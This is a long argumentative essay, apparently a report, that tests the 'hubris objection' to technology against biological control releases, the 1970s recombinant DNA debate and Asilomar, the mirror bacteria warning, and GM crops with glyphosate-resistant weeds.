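Success rates look higher when counted by pest, because practitioners often try several agents against the same one. Introduced insects brought 172 of 588 targeted insect pests (29 percent) under satisfactory control in at least one place. For weeds, Schwarzländer and colleagues report some control of 66 percent of the 175 species targeted. That measure is generous, since a species counts even if only one release in one country did moderate damage to it. The people who supplied the data worked in weed control and judged the impacts themselves, although editors checked their judgements for consistency.

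Some of these releases worked very well. In the 1880s a sap-sucking insect called the cottony cushion scale was ruining California's young citrus industry, and growers had failed to stop it even with hydrogen cyanide. The entomologist Albert Koebele found a beetle in Australia that ate the scale. According to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025), the first beetles were released in an orchard near Los Angeles in April 1889, and the infestation was over by the end of the year. In 2005 an invasive gall wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the native wiliwili tree. In 2008 researchers released a second wasp, whose young eat the first. Mark Wright, an insect ecologist at the University of Hawaii, told Undark that without the second wasp the tree might now be extinct.

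A success rate of one in ten shows overconfidence only if the people releasing the insects expected a higher rate, and the counts do not record what they expected. A failed introduction also usually does little harm. Two-thirds of the insects released against other insects never established themselves, as far as anyone recorded, so they could do no lasting harm.

### Testing what an insect will eat

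The best count of harm covers agents released to control weeds. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, traced 457 agents released up to 2008 and found that 60, or 13 percent, had attacked native or useful plants in the field. Some of these attacks lasted only days, after a swarm had eaten its target weed and moved on to nearby plants. The worrying cases are insects that can live indefinitely on a native or useful plant.

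Researchers now try to prevent such cases through host-specificity testing. Before releasing an insect to control a weed, they offer it native and commercially important plants that resemble the weed, starting with the weed's closest relatives, to see whether it feeds or lays eggs on them. In the United States, they then submit the results to a federal agency, which consults scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public. Undark reports that testing and permits take 3 to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million.

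Before 1960, researchers either did no testing or mainly checked that an insect would not attack crops. Over the next three decades they tested more relatives of the target weed, but usually ones from its home region. They did not routinely test plants native to the place of release until about 1990. Hinz and colleagues found that 18.2 percent of the agents first released up to 1960 attacked plants other than the target weed, compared with 9.9 percent of those first released from 1991 to 2008. That drop was just short of statistically significant. The drop was clearer when they counted each release separately, from 14.8 to 5.3 percent, and the share of agents causing sustained attacks fell from 12 to 1 percent.

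They also judge that 70 of the 132 distinct cases of attack could have been predicted from what was known before the release. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant concerned. In the remaining four, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly declared it safe, but none of those errors led to serious harm.

This is impressive, but "predictable" is a lenient category that includes 21 cases in which people had reason to expect some attack but underestimated how much. One of these cases involved the weevil *Larinus carlinae*, which Canadian researchers tested on five native thistles in the 1980s or shortly afterwards. They concluded that it was unlikely to attack native thistles and released it in 1990. It now feeds on several, including the threatened Pitcher's thistle, and population models suggest that it is hastening that plant's extinction. Hinz and colleagues count the damage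 as predictable because records from Europe had already shown the weevil living on several kinds of thistle.

When insects are released to control other insects, harm is harder to count, because few people notice when a native moth or fly becomes scarcer. Parasitic flies introduced against cabbage pests in New England also killed native silk moths. Hinz and colleagues cite evidence that the parasitic insects chosen for release became more specialised between 1985 and 2015, as did the agents used against weeds. Hajek, Hurley and Kenis (2016) defend the method as effective and environmentally responsible when used appropriately, but they too ask for more studies after release.

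Testing has improved prediction, but it hasn't made ecosystems much easier to forecast. Researchers who pick an insect that can survive on only one plant are predicting the insect's diet, not how the whole ecosystem will respond. But three species of seed-feeding fly became so abundant on their target weeds that they boosted some native species and disrupted the local ecology, which no feeding test would have revealed. An insect's diet can also evolve, though George Heimpel, who studies biological control at the University of Minnesota, told Undark that he knew of no introduced specialist that had switched to an entirely new kind of host.

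Caution can also prevent useful releases. Hinz and other researchers have identified several past biological control agents that succeeded but that regulators would probably reject today. A presumption against all releases would have protected Hawaii's native snails, some of which died out after officials introduced a predatory snail in the 1950s, but it would also have left the wiliwili tree unprotected from the gall wasp.

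### Mongooses and the climate

Matthews and Turner (2010), in *Of mongooses and mitigation*, compare such releases to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming, as they first did in a 2009 paper. Global warming is an unintended intervention in a complex system, and geoengineering would be a second, intended one to correct it. Ecologists have often tried such corrections, and many of them increased the total damage. Matthews and Turner infer that a second intervention reduces harm only when people understand the system very well. They think at least some attempts at geoengineering would probably make matters worse.

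The mongoose is a good example of misplaced confidence. In 1872 a planter brought small Indian mongooses to Jamaica to kill the rats in the sugar cane. Plantation profits rose, and planters elsewhere in the Caribbean and in Hawaii wanted mongooses too. The Nature Conservancy's *Island Mongoose* (2015) suggests that changes in how the plantations were run probably raised profits more than the mongooses did, since rats are active at night and mongooses by day. Holmes's *A plague of weasels and ticks* describes how the mongooses in Jamaica ate birds and reptiles that had fed on insects, and the number of ticks rose sharply.

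But people remember the mongoose because it went wrong. Popular Science's *Biocontrol* notes that cautionary tales get most of the media attention. A list of disasters gives no failure rate, because it omits the releases that did no harm. In the count by Hinz and colleagues, 9 percent of all weed agents attacked native plants. Serious damage is much rarer. Suckling and Sforza's *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99 percent of 512 agents. Meyer and Uhle cite Matthews and Turner's cases in support of a general human bias towards overestimating technical abilities, but the cases cannot show how common that error is.

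The full counts also have a selection problem, because they leave out toads and mongooses. The figures for insect pests count only insects released against them, and the latest edition of the weed catalogue no longer includes an earlier table on vertebrates. The low rates of harm are therefore poor evidence about predators that eat almost anything, nor is the toad good evidence about a carefully tested weevil. Anyone who uses these releases as a guide to planetary cooling has to argue that cooling is more like releasing the toad or more like releasing the weevil.

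The counts understate the harm because follow-up studies are missing. Heimpel says it is easier to find money for a pest that is still a problem than for one that has been dealt with. If researchers had properly checked only half of the 457 weed agents, and all 60 known to attack other plants came from that half, the rate among those checked would be 26 percent, not 13. The rate among the rest would probably be lower, since researchers are more likely to look where they suspect trouble. New Zealand offers a better check because it pays for years of monitoring and nationwide surveys. Quentin Paynter, who works on weed control there, told Undark that these had found occasional attacks on other plants but no major effects on crops or native species.

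Undark reports a later estimate by Hinz and colleagues that only about 5 percent of the weed agents released between 2009 and 2016 have attacked species other than their targets. Their earlier review excluded agents released after 2008 because harm might not yet have appeared or been published. The newer estimate deserves the same caution, especially since it took forty years for anyone to survey the cane toad's effects.

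Most of this is compatible with Matthews and Turner's conclusion, because they claim only that some attempts would probably backfire. Their condition about understanding the system is harder to defend. Koebele knew very little about the ecology of California, and his beetle worked because it attacked the scale insect. He needed only narrow knowledge, and he may also have been lucky.

### Taking a release back

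Some problems caused by these releases fade on their own. An insect that fails to establish dies out, and one that spreads to neighbouring plants but still depends on its target weed declines when the weed does. But an animal that can live without its target keeps breeding after people regret releasing it. Designers of insects engineered to spread face the same problem.

A control agent can also spread beyond the country that chose to release it. Of the 457 agents released against weeds, 67 spread to other countries on their own or by accident, and 14 of those have attacked plants other than their targets. The prickly pear moth did its worst damage this way. In 1957, authorities on some Caribbean islands released it against native cacti that they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either by flying or on nursery plants, and now threatens native prickly pears, including a critically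 endangered species. Hinz and colleagues say that people should have anticipated its arrival. Floridians had no part in the decision to release the moth, and they did not benefit from its success in Australia.

Queensland could easily have reversed the decision for only eight weeks, from the toads' arrival in June 1935 until the first release in August. During that time, all the toads in Australia lived in one pen at Gordonvale, where the Bureau could have fed them beetles. The later federal ban covered only further releases, and by then thousands of young toads were already loose around Gordonvale and Innisfail.

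## Recombinant DNA: the warnings of the 1970s and what followed

In 1974, a group of molecular biologists stopped their experiments before any harm was done, unlike the Queensland Bureau with its toads. They had just learned to move genes between species that never interbreed, and they feared that a bacterium altered in this way might escape and spread disease. No such epidemic followed, which seems to count against the hubris objection, though how much depends on why none occurred.

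### Joining DNA from different species

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA at particular places. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. A researcher can therefore cut open a plasmid, one of the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry, let a foreign gene attach to the loose ends, and put the enlarged ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene along with its own every time it divides.

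*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used one such enzyme to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, then inserted the result into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. When Boyer presented this work at a conference in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Boyer and Cohen, working with others, soon put toad DNA into *E. coli*, and Boyer was among several researchers who did the same with fruit fly DNA. Researchers hoped that bacteria would one day make human insulin and growth hormone. At the time, doctors could get insulin only from animals and growth hormone only from human corpses.

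In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that this bacterium lives in people's intestines. Berg consulted others and postponed that part of the experiment. After Boyer's talk at the 1973 conference, attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

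Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They reasoned that because *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, new DNA might spread widely "with unpredictable effects". They admitted that they were judging potential risks with hardly any data. Boyer and Cohen, who invented the technique, both signed, so at that point they were not overestimating what they could foresee.

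### Chargaff and Sinsheimer

Critics outside the committee thought a pause was not enough. Erwin Chargaff, an Austrian-born biochemist who had done important early work on DNA, objected mainly that nobody could undo a mistake. The Luxembourg magazine forum (2015) reports that he warned in *Science* in 1976 of the terrifying irrevocability of these experiments, and Khan (2008), in *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods*, reproduces his phrase "an irreversible attack on the biosphere". Unlike a chemical spill, which thins as it spreads, a bacterium multiplies. In this report's terms, Chargaff was denying that corrective control was possible.

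He also compared the work to splitting the atom. He thought that in both cases scientists had mistreated a nucleus and crossed a line they should have shrunk from. This objection treats a boundary as sacred, which is different from the hubris objection. *Doomsday*, Time magazine's report on the dispute, quotes him combining the two objections when he asked whether anyone had the right to counteract, irreversibly, "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists' ambition and curiosity.

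Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, stated the hubris objection more precisely. In a speech reported by Dixon (1975), he said that mankind had not earned the right to try genetic engineering because it "does not yet have the insight to forecast its consequences". He was thinking especially of what he called an evolutionary barrier, the genetic incompatibility that keeps most species from breeding with one another. Nobody could predict the effects of breaching this barrier without knowing what it was for. In *Recombinant DNA*, Sinsheimer (1976) described the technique as mankind extending its dominion again, this time over the course of evolution.

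Sinsheimer did not oppose genetics. In an earlier essay on applying genetics to human beings, from screening for inherited disease to test-tube babies and cloning, he granted that evolution had not prepared people for a "God-like role" but still preferred proceeding with all available wisdom to stagnating in fear. I count this in his favour, since he seems to have objected to a particular gap in knowledge and not to ambition itself.

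Cohen replied sarcastically to Chargaff, telling Time that people had been interfering with nature for centuries through breeding, vaccines and antibiotics, and that evolutionary wisdom had produced the gene combinations for plague, smallpox and polio. These diseases refute the idea that evolution is wise on our behalf, but they don't answer the worry about irreversibility. If anything, they strengthen it by showing what an unlucky combination of genes can do. Cohen also had no answer to Sinsheimer about the barrier. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, he acknowledged that natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes and that scientists still understood them poorly.

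Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, had a better argument. He said that the critics did not realise how hard it is for a microbe to become able to cause disease, and he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA, though this would have tested only the danger to himself. An organism that causes an epidemic has to survive outside the laboratory, reach a host, establish itself there and pass to the next host. A bacterium that lacks these abilities is unlikely to gain them all from one foreign gene. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, an essay in the Harvard Crimson in February 1977, argued that the question involved ecology and population growth, which need quite different concepts from molecular genetics. The argument was meant to reassure, but it also implies that the people who could build the new organisms were not the best placed to predict how they would behave.

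The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, estimated how quickly natural bacteria would outcompete an altered strain. Most foreign genes are useless to a bacterium and slow its growth. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH considered an altered strain that makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival. It calculated that the strain would fall to one part in a million in about 200 generations, or about eight days if a generation lasts an hour.

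The calculation is reassuring only if the new gene is known to slow the altered strain's growth. If the gene makes the strain grow 10 percent faster, then by the same arithmetic a strain that starts as one cell in a million takes over in about the same time. NIH noted that a gene could give the strain an advantage by conferring resistance to an antibiotic in use or by letting the bacterium live on a nutrient that its rivals cannot digest.

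### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that nobody had invited ecologists with a global point of view.

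The meeting agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated hazard, but that some should wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. Cohen voted no, protesting that he could not support something without seeing its wording. James Watson, another signer of the 1974 letter, also voted no. He had wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions being proposed.

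The most original idea at Asilomar was biological containment, championed by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner. Walls and air filters depend on people using them properly. Brenner proposed also using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would correct itself.

In June 1976 NIH turned these principles into stricter, more detailed rules. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary open laboratory bench to a sealed building with air locks and showers. For riskier work they also required weakened bacteria that an NIH committee had certified. Experiments with DNA from primates needed more protection than experiments with DNA from simpler organisms, partly because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. The rules banned the experiments that looked most dangerous and any deliberate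 release into the environment. A laboratory that broke them would lose its NIH money, though scientists with other funding did not have to comply.

NIH was unusually frank about how little it knew. It wrote that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", who believed that escapes were very unlikely and that an escaped organism would probably do no serious harm. It added that future events might not conform to these judgements. If two safeguards fail independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both will fail one time in a million. But an unexpectedly hardy bacterium would be more likely both to escape and to survive afterwards, so the true chance of both safeguards failing must be higher than that. Even so, the document shows little of the arrogance that premise 4 of the objection requires.

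### Testing the fear on mice

Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, points out that the rules forbade the very experiments that could show whether the danger was real. To find out, NIH scientists carried out one of the feared experiments under strict containment. They chose polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice and can cause tumours in them, and tested whether bacteria carrying its DNA could give mice the infection.

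In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) measured how infectious the DNA was without the virus's protein coat or a bacterium around it, which they needed to know to interpret their main experiment. Injected DNA did infect mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than whole virus particles. Mice that swallowed the DNA did not become infected, even at doses at least a thousand times larger than an infectious injection. In the main experiment, the team put a copy of the viral DNA into a plasmid in weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. These mice did not become infected either.

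This was a good test, because the experimenters picked a case in which they would probably have seen the harm if it existed. It covered only one virus and one kind of host, so it could not rule out that another combination would be worse. But it did undermine the scenario that had alarmed Pollack in 1971, in which gut bacteria deliver a tumour virus to the people who carry them.

By then the rules were already loosening. A meeting of specialists in 1977 had concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of the work, could not realistically turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Researchers had also completed more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm, and had found evidence that bacteria swap genes in nature by similar processes. NIH made its first major revision in December 1978 and then revised the rules about every three months. The scientists who pressed for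 looser rules had an interest in the outcome, since the controls were expensive and Congress was considering laws they disliked. But they could now cite experiments to support their case, which neither side had been able to do in 1974.

### Why no disaster followed

One explanation is that the critics were wrong, and I think they were wrong to fear an epidemic spread by *E. coli* K-12. The biology is stronger evidence for this than the clean safety record, which was weak evidence at first. Even if each investigation had carried a 1.2 percent chance of causing harm, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that 250 of them caused none. By the mid-1990s researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health, which ruled out a risk anywhere near that size.

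Sinsheimer's claim that scientists could not forecast the consequences holds up rather better, though. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter admitted that they could not. Their fears turned out to be exaggerated, which was also a failure of prediction, but it did much less harm than the one about the toad.

The precautions may have worked, but the record would look just as clean if they had been unnecessary. Events after 1978 help a little to distinguish the two possibilities. If strict containment alone had been preventing an epidemic, relaxing it while the number of experiments grew enormously should have caused some accidents, and it didn't. However, laboratories never stopped using weakened bacteria, which was probably the most important precaution.

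The third possibility is that the work did not test the objection. The 1976 rules kept recombinant organisms indoors, out of the complex systems that the objection is about. We can learn a great deal about K-12 from millions of flasks of it, but almost nothing about how a vigorous wild organism with a useful new gene would behave in soil or a lake. This seems to me the most important of the three explanations for anyone citing recombinant DNA as a precedent, as defenders of genetically modified crops might, because a crop has to grow outdoors and its breeders want it to thrive there.

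Fredrickson argues that we should judge Asilomar only by what people knew at the time, leaving out both the absence of disasters and the benefits that followed. That is the right rule for assigning blame, but someone deciding about the next technology also needs to know what happened afterward.

### When the charge of playing God fades

Meyer and Uhle use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as their example of a technology that people stopped calling hubristic. Critics of early IVF commonly accused doctors of playing God, but by 2015, with more than five million IVF babies born, the accusation had become rare. Meyer and Uhle admit that this invites the suspicion that "hubris" is only a name for conservative feelings that wear off. They answer that the charge faded because people had shown they could control the technique and did not seriously misuse it.

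That is probably part of the truth, but familiarity may also have contributed. Not everybody was satisfied. Science Musings (1987) describes an essay in which Chargaff, by then in his eighties, fiercely condemned IVF nearly nine years after the first such birth. He complained that researchers knew too much about the machinery of life and were using that knowledge to meddle with human fate, an objection that healthy births could not answer.

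Competence was also easy to demonstrate with IVF, because each treatment is a separate attempt, a failure does not spread to other people, and a clinic can stop at any time. Recombinant DNA research in a sealed laboratory shares most of these features, but a self-replicating organism released outdoors has none of them.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards making mirror bacteria, called on their colleagues not to create them. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each, so their proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and the group thought that doing so was probably at least a decade away.

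They based the call on how organisms defend themselves. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect or destroy a microbe whose molecules all have the opposite shape. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control it. If the mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In this version of the hubris objection, the scientists can say which natural checks they expect to be missing, whereas in 1974 Berg's committee could say only that the effects were unpredictable.

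Some researchers, including chemists who study mirror-image molecules, think the alarm is premature. They say that a living mirror cell is too remote to justify restrictions now, that it might starve because the food around it would have the wrong handedness, and that a ban could extend to mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down. The scientists who raised the alarm reply that they do not oppose research on the molecules themselves. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins without building anything alive, but directly testing whether the whole organism would flourish outdoors would mean running the risk.

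In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, scientists met at Asilomar again. They discussed mirror bacteria and also organisms designed for use outside containment, whose release the 1976 rules had forbidden.

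## Genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that breeders could not have given it by traditional methods. Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, a little over twenty years after biologists first moved genes between species in the laboratory. Most of these crops could survive a weedkiller that would kill an ordinary plant, make a protein that killed insects feeding on them, or do both. Philosophers have debated hubris in more detail over GM crops than over almost any other technology. The developers also left written predictions, which three decades of harvests have tested.

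### Comstock's replies

Gary Comstock, an American philosopher from an Iowa farming family, spent years writing against GM agriculture, first opposing a growth hormone for dairy cows, then weedkiller-tolerant crops and genetically altered animals, and finally all of it. *Vexing Nature* collects these essays and explains why he changed his mind. Part of the reason was personal. He had readily approved of GM insulin for his diabetic friends, and he met a plant biologist who was trying to protect cassava, a staple of poor farmers, from viruses. But he puts more weight on the weakness of the arguments against GM, including fourteen intrinsic ones, nearly all of which are meant to support the claim that genetic engineering is unnatural.

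Several objections to GM crops fail quickly. People who object that scientists are playing God have to say which God they mean, because some Jewish mystics think God expects people to help improve the world. Moving a gene does not transfer an essence, since a bacterium given a fruit fly's gene for eye colour does not become at all like a fly. Comstock (2010) adds in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods* that anyone who objects to GM crops for turning life into a commodity should object equally to the sale of ordinary wheat and pigs.

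He is less convincing on the charge that GM crops give people unprecedented power. He replies that agriculture did too. The world's population grew from about five million to more than a hundred million within four or five thousand years of the change to farming, and he thinks people are no worse off for it. This example shows that a power is not wrong merely because it is new, but not that anyone can foresee what a new power will do, which the first farmers could not. Farming also spread over thousands of years, whereas GM varieties made up half of the American soybean harvest by 1999, their fourth season.

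The sixth objection on Comstock's list is that agricultural biotechnology exhibits "arrogance, hubris, and disaffection". He treats this as a claim about how the work affects the people who do it. Surgical students lose their horror of cutting into flesh, and he grants that researchers who alter animals might similarly become less sensitive to suffering. But he denies that this is inevitable and points to plant biologists who use genetic engineering only to improve staple crops for the world's neediest people.

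That answers the charge of coldness well, but it does not address the hubris objection. A biologist may care deeply about poor farmers and still be far too sure of how weeds will respond to her crop.

### Sandler's restatement and Moula's reply

Ronald Sandler, an American environmental philosopher, argued in 2004 that Comstock had misread the critics. According to Sandler, they object to the ambition to control and manipulate nature, an attitude people maintain despite its poor record. He derived from this a presumption against GM crops, but he did not want a general ban. He ended up close to Comstock's position, endorsing some crops and opposing others.

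Sandler's 2007 book *Character and Environment*, as described in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, offers a test for whether a GM crop expresses hubris. People should support a technology only if they have reason to believe that it will not disrupt the ecosystems they depend on. Sandler thinks most GM crops fail this test because they are part of an industrial agriculture that harms soils, depletes water and takes away poor people's livelihoods. He thinks golden rice passes, so not all GM crops express hubris. A non-profit organisation developed golden rice to supply vitamin A, whose absence from the diet blinds many children. The rice is meant to be given free to poor farmers, who can cross it with local varieties.

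The reviewer disagrees and thinks that all GM crops reflect the false belief that people are wise enough to control nature "down to the genome". But controlling something in finer detail does not always make the result harder to predict. An ordinary cross between two plants reshuffles thousands of genes whose effects the breeder does not know, while an engineer may add a single gene whose product she has studied for years. The reviewer also repeats the Indian activist Vandana Shiva's complaint that golden rice replaces bathua, a wild plant rich in vitamin A that was freely available before modern rice farming. That complaint, if true, would count equally against golden rice and vitamin pills.

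Payam Moula, a philosopher at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, raised four objections to Sandler's argument in *GM Crops, the Hubris Argument and the Nature of Agriculture* (2015). He argues that agriculture is thoroughly technological and therefore radically different from nature. He finds it hard to say what "control" and "manipulation" mean in farming, which consists almost entirely of both. He also argues that GM crops differ too much from one another for a single presumption to cover them. Finally, he says that even if Sandler is right about hubris, the concept doesn't help people evaluate a particular crop.

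Moula's argument about agriculture succeeds only against critics who equate hubris with disrespect for nature. A soybean field is artificial, but the weeds and insects in it still evolve, and its pollen blows beyond it. The field is therefore still part of a complex system, which is all that premise 1 of the hubris objection requires.

He is right about control, since ploughs and irrigation ditches also control nature. Unless Sandler can say how much control is too much, his charge applies to all farming. Meyer and Uhle's definition avoids this difficulty because it compares people's confidence with their evidence and sets no limit on control.

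The strongest objection to Sandler's presumption is that GM crops differ so much from one another. Virus-resistant cassava and weedkiller-tolerant soybeans have little in common except a laboratory method. Conventional breeders have also produced crops that tolerate weedkillers, and farmers who rely on those put the same selection pressure on weeds. A presumption should depend on the trait and on how farmers will use it.

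In his thesis, *Ethical aspects of crop biotechnology in agriculture*, Moula calls Sandler's account the most structured so far but concludes that hubris should play no role in evaluating these crops. This goes too far, because the company selling the seed often supplies the facts for the evaluation. If that company has overestimated its foresight before, a regulator should trust its next forecast less. Moula's criticism defeats Sandler's presumption against a whole class of plants, but it leaves regulators with a reason to distrust particular forecasters.

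### The precautionary principle

Many opponents of GM crops, especially in Europe, have relied on the precautionary principle instead. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The European Union invoked the principle to justify the moratorium on new GM crops that was in force when Comstock wrote.

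Comstock accepts that the principle supports a moratorium, since GM crops might damage the environment. But he also imagines that global warming ruins harvests, and that billions of hungry people clear forests and hunt endangered animals. GM crops that tolerate drought or salty soil might prevent this. Nobody is certain that they would, but under the principle this uncertainty is no reason to postpone them. So the principle implies both that we must not develop GM crops and that we must. Comstock adapts the argument from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who pointed out that a catastrophe is logically possible whether or not scientists pursue research on recombinant DNA.

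The Rio wording rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not require anyone to act, so the contradiction does not follow. A government can consistently hold that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying either a ban or a drought-tolerant crop, and then choose between them on other grounds. The declaration also limits the principle to threats of serious or irreversible damage, a condition that Comstock leaves out when he quotes it. His argument works against a stronger rule that forbids every course of action whose safety is uncertain. This rule would forbid both planting the crops and banning them, because a ban also has uncertain results.

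Comstock's more practical complaint is that the weaker reading avoids contradiction but gives little guidance. At 13 he had a summer job looking after horses at a camp, and the best advice he could offer the riders, "Be careful!", did not help anyone ride. He would prefer recommendations for each crop, based on field tests not funded by industry.

Unlike the precautionary principle, the hubris objection applies only when people overestimate their ability to predict or correct a system. A developer who admits that she doesn't know where her crop's pollen will go is not overestimating herself, though a precautionary regulator may still stop her. The hubris objection also helps people choose between two uncertain courses by directing attention to which one they could reverse. They can lift a ban, and they can stop sowing an annual crop that dies after harvest, but a perennial grass that seeds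 itself can keep spreading after they stop sowing it.

Both arguments can make people forget the downsides of doing nothing. In *GMO or not GMO* (2019), an article from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson observes that the European Union's risk assessment of GM crops does not address their benefits. He also criticises both sides for arguing as if the only choice were between all GM crops and none. In KTH's *Growing genetically-modified food is a "moral obligation"*, Moula cites 25 years of European research that found GM varieties no more harmful to health than other crops, and asks about the risks of not growing them.

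Comstock tries to explain caution about food with an experiment in which shoppers could bid to swap an ordinary pork sandwich for an irradiated one. After a neutral description of irradiation, the bids settled at about 20 cents. They rose to 80 cents among people who then read an industry group's praise of the process, and fell to zero among those who read an activist group's attack on it, whether or not they also read the praise. Comstock thinks this response is rational, since a shopper with plenty of other food loses nothing by refusing. Farmers and seed companies, by contrast, had a great deal to gain from the new crops, and warnings slowed them down much less.

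### Weeds that survive glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, blocks an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Because it kills nearly every kind of plant, farmers used to spray it mainly before sowing annual crops or between the rows of orchards and vineyards. Monsanto's scientists gave soybeans a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so that farmers could spray a growing field and kill the weeds without killing the soybeans.

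The company forecast the market well. *Genetically-Engineered Herbicide Tolerance* (Fraley, Kishore and colleagues, 1987) predicted that the first modified crops would be on sale by the early 1990s and would begin to change weed control dramatically by 2000. The first date was slightly too early, but the second was right. *The impact of glyphosate-tolerant crops on the use of other herbicides* (Shaner, 2000) predicted that glyphosate-tolerant soybeans would cover 60 to 80 percent of the American soybean area by 2001. It attributed their rapid acceptance partly to low cost and simplicity, and reported that farmers had greatly reduced their use of other herbicides.

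Monsanto's forecast about weeds was much worse. Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues (1997) judged in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance. They wrote that few plants are naturally resistant and that long and extensive use of glyphosate had produced no verified case of resistance in the field. Researchers had had only limited success in selecting resistant crop plants in the laboratory. Enzyme changes that kept glyphosate out also seemed likely to make a weed less able to survive. The complex manipulations that Monsanto had needed to make its crops were "unlikely to be duplicated in nature".

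There was already evidence against the forecast when it appeared. Its reference list includes a 1996 conference report of glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass in Australia, which other tests later confirmed. By about 2012 weed scientists had counted 21 kinds of glyphosate-resistant weed, 13 of them in the United States. The international database of herbicide-resistant weeds now lists about 60 species.

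Glyphosate's clean record was weak evidence because it came from a different way of using the herbicide. *Evolution In Action*, a review of the resistant weeds, found that few weeds had become resistant where farmers used glyphosate in the older ways. In the cases that did occur, farmers had sprayed very persistently and done little else to control the weeds. Glyphosate-tolerant crops made this practice normal over a vast area. The accuracy of Monsanto's first forecast thus helped make the second wrong, since each farmer who adopted the crop gave weeds another field in which to evolve resistance.

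The number of weeds in farmers' fields also explains why laboratory searches were a poor guide. Suppose only one weed seedling in a billion can survive glyphosate, and a field has 100 seedlings per square metre, or a million per hectare. Twenty million hectares, roughly the area Shaner expected, would hold 20 trillion seedlings, of which 20,000 would survive. The survivors would then set seed on ground the farmer had cleared of their competitors. Researchers could therefore search a great many plants, find no resistant ones and wrongly conclude that none would appear in the fields.

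Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that has become one of the worst weeds in American cotton and soybeans, became resistant to glyphosate without an altered enzyme. Some resistant plants carry more than a hundred copies of the gene for the normal enzyme and make too much of it for glyphosate to block. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a 1992 paper on carrot cells that had multiplied the same gene when exposed to glyphosate in a laboratory, but they thought such results unlikely to recur under normal field conditions.

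Advice about the general danger of resistance was available in 1997, although no one could have known then which weed would become resistant first, or when. Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (March 1997) reported on a review by Jonathan Gressel, who concluded that weeds faced fewer obstacles to evolving resistance than experts had thought. Many of those experts were dismissing plans to manage resistance as unnecessary. Gressel favoured herbicide-resistant crops, and had called them a moral imperative for world food production in the title of a 1992 article. Bradshaw and colleagues cite that article and a 1990 paper in which he modelled how rotating and mixing herbicides could delay resistance.

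Failing to plan for a wrong forecast is therefore more blameworthy than making one. *My View*, a commentary on the resistant weeds, recommends growing a wider range of crops, using a wider range of herbicides, and including some methods of weed control that need no herbicide. These measures would have been worthwhile even if resistance had seemed unlikely. But they cost money every year, and a farmer who pays for them can still get resistant seeds or pollen from a neighbour who does not, so it would be unfair to call every farmer who skipped them arrogant.

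Weeds were also evolving resistance to herbicides in conventional crops long before 1996. The 2012 count included 116 kinds of weed that resisted a different group of herbicides, compared with 21 that resisted glyphosate. This supports Moula's view that the breeding method is the wrong thing to judge.

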